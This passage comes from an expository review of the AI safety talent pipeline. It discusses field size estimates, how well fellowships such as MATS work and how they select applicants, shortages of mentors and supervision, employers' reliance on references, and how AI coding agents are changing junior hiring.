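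The remedies proposed so far are modest. The review suggests that programmes share details of promising applicants they reject, with permission, or invite them straight to a later round elsewhere. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, offers template letters that direct applicants to other ways of learning.

The review's figures warrant some caution. Its author had been in the field for four months, relied heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving, and warned that many of the available sources were old or unreliable. The author also could not always tell whether those sources counted policy work as "research".

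### How many people work in the field

The usual figures for the size of the field come from Stephen McAleese. He counted about 300 full-time equivalents (two half-time people make one) in technical AI safety in 2022, plus about 100 in policy and other non-technical work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he raised these figures to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

McAleese listed organisations, then used their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to guess how many people at each worked on safety. The count leaves out academics and others who do relevant work at places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. It also leaves out most independent researchers, the group Kross wanted to join. The figures for large companies also look low. McAleese counted 30 technical FTEs at Google DeepMind, but a commenter thought the safety team had more than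 40 people.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising, and inferred that the true 2025 figure might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than his estimate, which would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that he had found more organisations, but also that the new method counts each organisation's present staff in every year since it was founded, which inflates the early figures. The upward revisions are therefore weaker evidence of an undercount than they seem. The doubling since 2022 is also only approximate, because it compares two lists made in different ways. McAleese's fitted curve shows technical staff growing by 21 per cent a year.

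### What fellowships achieve

MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10 per cent founded organisations. If every programme did as well, the fellows finishing in 2026 would add 1,600 to 2,000 workers in one year, more than the 1,100 people McAleese counted in the whole field. Some fellows complete two or three programmes, so the number of distinct people would be lower, and the field is certainly larger than McAleese's count. Even so, fellowships in general are unlikely to place close to 80 per cent of their participants in new jobs.

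MATS can be expected to do better than most programmes because it is prestigious, takes people with research experience, and puts them in daily contact with possible employers. Short or remote programmes offer less of this, and programmes that admit people with only a mild interest in AI safety will probably lose more of them afterwards. The spring 2026 review mentions a comparison of several programmes that also found a figure of about 80 per cent, but its author advised caution about the number.

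The figure also doesn't show how many of these careers MATS caused. MATS accepts about one applicant in eighteen and picks people who look likely to succeed in AI safety, so many of them would have found a way in without it. If, say, 60 per cent of fellows would have done so, the programme changed the outcome for 20 per cent and perhaps sped up the rest. That would still be a good result.

Mentors' opinions have a similar weakness. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that mentors thought 77 per cent of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a lead-author paper for a top conference, and that 41 per cent could get an offer from an AI laboratory's safety team. The mentors had chosen the fellows themselves, and their predictions don't show what the fellows could have done before the programme.

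In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants as good enough to consider. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. The two groups must be fairly similar, so MATS could get a much better estimate of how much difference a place makes by following both for a few years and allowing for people who got in from the waiting list.

### Selecting people by visible evidence

Kross complained that funders and employers overlook useful people whose abilities are hard to check. MATS has published enough about its selection to test part of this. In summer 2026 it used language models to screen applicants and score their materials, and about 60 per cent of those who passed the first screen went no further. For experimental work, research skills made up 50 per cent of the score, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. Mathematics was a fifth of technical execution,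 or only 7 per cent of the total. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the work they wanted to do. A brilliant researcher from a distant field could therefore lose 20 points out of 100 before any mentor saw the application.

MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* checks how well the score predicted mentors' choices. In random pairs of one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they did not, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Much of that is circular, because mentors could not rank applicants whom the score had already eliminated. Among applicants who reached the mentors, the figure was 68 per cent.

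A score can also agree with mentors without predicting good research. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the score with results on a separate take-home test and suggests the score predicts selection better than performance. But only 87 people took the test, and all had already done well enough to be invited, which makes any real relationship harder to detect.

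In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant to an earlier cohort reports that mentors asked mostly about two machine-learning projects and showed little interest in the applicant's software engineering or in a survey paper on AI deception. Kross, with commercial programming experience and an interest in theory, would probably have found those interviews discouraging.

Programmes therefore very likely reject some people who would have done well, but the evidence does not show that those people share Kross's particular strengths or that a different test would find them.

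Wentworth makes the complaint more strongly with an example of two newcomers. One works on a hard problem and has no results to show, while the other produces modest but visible results. Anyone who chooses between them on results will pick the second, even if the hard problem is the one that matters. Critics on LessWrong call this "streetlighting", after the man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. They complain that the field steers newcomers away from theory, and one wanted funders to move a lot of money from existing research to talented beginners willing to attack the central difficulties on their own.

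McAleese's list suggests that such beginners could hope for few salaried jobs. It includes about 120 full-time-equivalent staff at organisations devoted to interpretability, but only eight at active organisations working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents and their goals. One of the eight is at Orthogonal, the nonprofit whose founder had given Kross hope. At MATS, theory was not obviously harder to enter than experimental work. Of the people who selected the theory track, 5.2 per cent got an offer, compared with 6.4 per cent for experimental work. But applicants could select several tracks, so some of the successful theory applicants may have gone to experimental mentors.

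The funders argue that most people with nothing to show have made no progress, and that an outsider can't easily pick out the exceptions. Similarly, a defender of experimental work asked one of the critics, who favoured theory, how a theorist would find out from real-world evidence that a theory was wrong. BlueDot asks transition grantees for milestones and weekly updates, partly to help them notice when an approach is failing. This suits experiments well, but a theorist may have little to report for months, whether the work is going well or badly.

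Suppose a six-month trial costs $31,500, and that 30% of applicants with visible results turn out to be good researchers, but only 5% of those without. A funder then pays $105,000 for each good researcher in the first group and $630,000 for each in the second. The second group is the better investment only if its good researchers are worth more than six times as much. Someone who believes we will learn little about much more capable systems from experiments on present models could accept that price. A funder who thinks the experiments are useful won't accept it, and can reasonably ask for a work sample first.

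## Hiring since 2023

Employers choosing between newcomers face much the same problem as funders, but for them a bad choice wastes supervision time as well as money. Since 2023, training places have multiplied and safety teams have grown, yet many people who retrain still can't find a job.

### Too few mentors or too few places

A few weeks before Kross's post, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo (2023) argued in *AGI safety career advice* that the field lacked mentors. He told people with little research experience that their main priority should be finding the best possible mentor, for example in a professor's laboratory or through an internship at an AI company. He said the mentor did not have to work on alignment, since most of the best ones didn't, but a PhD supervisor should at least be keen on something relevant to it. He advised anyone working without a mentor to choose research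 where they could quickly tell whether it was going well.

Ngo's advice suited Kross badly, because Ngo thought junior researchers should treat conceptual work as useless until they had turned it into code or theorems themselves, and Kross wanted a partner to help with the proofs. Ngo also listed Wentworth's work on abstraction among the directions that newcomers overrate, but a commenter replied that the critiques Ngo linked to described the work's core ideas as promising.

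Marius Hobbhahn, who had just started a safety organisation called Apollo Research, thought the field had too few places. Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) estimates that there were between 2 and 20 suitable people for every place. The lower figure is for people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting, and the higher one is for people who could do so within half a year with decent mentoring.

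Hobbhahn had no solid method for the estimate and admitted that he was biased as a founder. Taken at face value, though, the estimate partly supports Ngo. It implies that for every 100 places, 200 people could contribute almost at once and 2,000 could after some mentoring, so 90 per cent of those people would need a mentor first.

Hobbhahn answered that every senior researcher was once a junior one, and that many fairly junior people would already make good mentors because they had managed people elsewhere or had good instincts for research. New organisations would give them the chance to learn, and could begin by repeating or extending other people's work instead of waiting for a great research plan. One reader asked why advertised salaries were so high if suitable people were so plentiful. Employers were probably competing for the few people who could work without help and turning away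 the many who couldn't.

However, founding an organisation was hard. Few people have both the business skills and the research ability it takes, and the most experienced researchers usually had good jobs at large laboratories. Money was short after FTX collapsed, and Hobbhahn suspected that earlier disappointments had made funders cautious. For example, Open Philanthropy had given a large early grant to OpenAI, which later became a leading developer of more powerful AI.

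Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy replied that the organisation wanted to spend more on AI safety, but that nobody else there worked mainly on technical research grants. Open Philanthropy also set a higher standard for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to study or change career, because new organisations with young founders often ran into complications. An LTFF manager expected to put independent researchers ahead of most new organisations even if the fund's donations doubled.

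By January 2026 money was much less of an obstacle. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd counted about a dozen venture capital firms focused on AI safety and several incubators. He thought the field still badly needed founders.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

In winter and spring 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, for 30 minutes to two hours each to find out what employers wanted. The resulting report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), divides workers into three types. *Iterators* run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. *Connectors* link theory to experiments and originate new agendas. *Amplifiers* know enough to do research but are most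 useful managing or supporting other people.

| Employer or funder | Whom it wanted most | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators, then Amplifiers | They had a backlog of experiments |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine-learning engineers | The founder usually supplied the ideas |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then Iterators | They needed more managers as they grew |
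| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators, then Connectors | They preferred a few established directions |

Universities also wanted Iterators most, but valued Connectors more than companies and small organisations did.

Kross's interests and self-described strengths were closest to a Connector's, and hardly anyone was hiring Connectors without a record of good ideas. One interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Kross had wished for a test of the kinds of thinking that alignment requires. A few interviewees thought intelligence measures or programming tests could pick out Connectors, but most interviewees trusted only long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. Iterators are easier to recognise, from their papers, their code and how fast they work. An engineer in Kross's position therefore had much better prospects in experimental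 work than in theory, though yams and colleagues warned that a capable outsider might need six months or more of study first.

The report gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many interviews support a ranking. It also leaves out much purely theoretical research, for which yams and colleagues saw few openings. The project began as a check on the common claim that the field was short of research leaders, which early interviews only partly supported. The claim held mainly for mid-sized organisations, and even they often needed people skills more than ideas.

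### What leaders told 80,000 Hours

*Survey results* (2025), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, covers a broader sample. It summarises the answers of 38 people who run organisations working to make advanced AI go well, including policy groups. Asked how newcomers should prepare, they mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, then the Talos Fellowship and MATS. Several said that a course or fellowship gives talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background in AI to be hired for roles other than technical research, which is the work Kross wanted.

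The leaders found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and Europeans who knew about AI. They also strongly advised applicants to publish their work, including blog posts, comments and small projects, because employers need to know that an applicant can do the work and has initiative. The survey appeared as a short newsletter that leaves out the questions and how many people gave each answer, and it does not separate technical employers from the rest.

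### Why employers rely on references

John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. His report gives the clearest explanation of why trained people struggle to find work. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so hiring too many overwhelms the senior staff, even if the organisation can afford the salaries. Organisations therefore look for people who can set their own direction and contribute straight away.

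Suppose an organisation has five senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, and each junior needs supervision for three years. It has 15 junior places, but only five come free each year. If 500 people apply, it can take 1 per cent of them, however many are good. Someone who already works independently doesn't use up a junior place, so the organisation can hire as many such people as it can afford.

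Employers find it hard to tell from outside whether someone can work independently. Degrees and interviews reveal little about this, and a published paper doesn't show how much help its author had. Employers therefore give most weight to having worked with the applicant, or to a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they know. For the same reason, they like to hire from fellowships, where a mentor has watched the applicant work for months.

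Kidd described the same problem from the manager's side. At OpenAI people might manage 10 to 20 others, and Kidd believed one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Employers ask whether a new person is worth the extra management and could soon manage others. Kidd said this is why people with a moderate amount of retraining often can't get hired, even though Anthropic's team was tripling each year.

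Teichman's report synthesises impressions, gives no figures, and describes only the employers' side. It also notes exceptions, including large organisations that could have supervised more people but couldn't get new posts approved, and AI companies that often fill engineering jobs from their existing staff. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the spring 2026 review, mentions BlueDot research that reached a similar conclusion.

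If Teichman is right, Kross's problem is harder than the 2023 post suggests. A person can write essays and build projects alone in the evenings, but can't get a reference that way. The usual way to get one is through a full-time fellowship, and applicants for those need evidence too.

Publishing is still worthwhile, because it can persuade a mentor to take someone on, and the mentor can later persuade an employer. Kidd told applicants that they need both a good piece of work with their name on it and references from trusted people. One reader of Hobbhahn's post, an experienced machine-learning engineer, commented that they had worked independently on alignment for about a year and a half while many organisations turned down their applications. The reader linked to a recorded talk and later added that the post had led to a good position. This case shows that public writing can lead to the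 right introduction, but not how often it does.

### AI tools and junior work

Teichman's interviewees expected AI to make entry even harder. Teams had begun to give whole software features to AI agents, and senior engineers got far more out of them than juniors. Senior engineers noticed when an agent's code was badly designed and told it what to fix, while juniors often accepted bad code that someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They expected research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and judge what is worth doing without constant guidance, to become more valuable.

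Africa (2026) similarly argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that easier execution mostly benefits senior researchers with good taste, and wants the field to stop funding implementation capacity. That would make it harder to get a grant to learn to run experiments.

Forecasts differ on whom organisations will want instead. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed still preferred Iterators but expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Kidd expected demand to move towards Amplifiers, because AI lowers the technical skill people need and leaves management as the constraint. Kross might welcome greater demand for Connectors, but a Connector still has to convince someone that their ideas are good.

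The most detailed evidence from later in 2026 comes from Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Hiring managers had begun to put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical knowledge and implementation. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes figures from the full report showing that since early 2025, juniors had fallen from 27 to 9 per cent of technical hires and from 21 to 14 per cent of technical staff. A Chinese news summary, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), adds that in April about a third of machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

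These figures fit Teichman's forecast, but they sound worse for juniors than they are. Anthropic tripled in size over roughly the same period. If its technical departments tripled too, the number of juniors doubled, from 21 among every 100 technical staff to 42 among 300. The share may also have fallen because Anthropic promoted its juniors, or because it attracted more experienced applicants as it became better known. The study covers the whole company, not only its safety teams. Anthropic also sells the agents it credits with the change. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers question the motives behind the report and its framing ahead of a possible stock-market listing.

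Google DeepMind's safety team has been more open about whom it wants to hire. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, write that applicants need not be experienced researchers, since some roles depend more on engineering. They care most about how productive an engineer is with strong coding agents. All their engineering interviews allow agents, and they expect that most people who refuse to use them will fail. They also look for self-starters and for people who take extreme risks from AI seriously. Applicants send a CV and, ideally, a short note on why they would fit and why they want the job. A member of staff reads the note. The interviews that follow usually take at least a couple of months.

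This process doesn't include references, although colleagues may still ask around informally. It is more encouraging for someone like Kross than anything in the MATS reports, because a working programmer can practise with coding agents on the job and write the note in an evening. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, also saw growing demand for software engineering relative to machine-learning research, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. Kidd thought young people had a good chance because the tools are new and some older engineers have barely used them.

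Experience still helps a great deal. Google's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), an April advertisement, asks for at least five years of software development. In June, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight safety organisations and classed 6 per cent of them, or about four, as open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small and misses jobs that organisations fill without advertising. Programmers may find more openings outside research. Of the 645 AI-company advertisements that *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) examines, 49 per cent called for information security skills, 39 per cent for software engineering and 37 per cent for research.

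If employers stop training juniors, they will eventually run short of seniors. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) makes this argument about software in general, and notes that a developer who learns badly in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until 2030 or later. In AI safety, the shortage of seniors would make supervision even scarcer than it already is.

The people who made these forecasts have a mixed record or none. One reader of Teichman's report asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report had held up, since newcomers could train as Connectors or Amplifiers for jobs that never appear. Teichman replied that MATS had not formally assessed it, but thought that the three types remained useful and that the predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change", and suggested looking again in two years. But yams and colleagues had written that their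 interviewees' predictions did not agree, so there was little for later events to confirm. Another reader asked where juniors should go to gain experience, and got no answer.

### Proposed remedies

MATS runs the kind of programme its reports recommend, and both reports invite donations, so its proposals call for some caution, but they aren't simply advertising. Some of Teichman's interviewees complained that three-month fellowship projects are too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision, and they wanted longer evaluations. These would give employers better evidence but keep people away from their day jobs for longer, so they would mainly help those who can already afford to leave.

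Other employers suggested four-week work trials purely to assess candidates. These trials would produce less research but could screen four or five times as many people. An engineer might be able to fit one into annual and unpaid leave, and so attempt it without resigning. But unless the number of jobs also grows, each candidate would be only a fifth to a quarter as likely to be hired, and many would use up their leave without getting a job.

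Standard assessments by mentors look more useful. Employers learn little from academic recommendations because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. Teichman proposes that a mentor whom employers know give each departing fellow a structured evaluation of their research taste, speed, communication and independence. Even a short placement could then support applications to many employers. Kross's few weeks in Wentworth's online group might have produced such an evaluation. People who can't find a mentor would gain nothing, and the assessments would lose their value if mentors inflated them to help their fellows.

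*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven leaders or recruiters. Its proposals include joint recruitment by several employers, shared lists of vetted candidates, and ways to test fit with less commitment. A single application to several organisations would save a lot of time for people with day jobs.

Hiring more research managers would ease the shortage of supervision. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with Kidd, says these roles are hard to fill because most people who care about AI safety want to do research themselves. Managers need some familiarity with the research but don't have to be great researchers, and experience managing projects or people in other fields counts. In the earlier example, if managers took on enough work that each senior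 researcher could supervise four juniors instead of three, the organisation would have 20 junior places instead of 15. A project manager with a day job could apply directly for a management role. Kross, whose post lists no management experience, would benefit mainly from the extra junior places.
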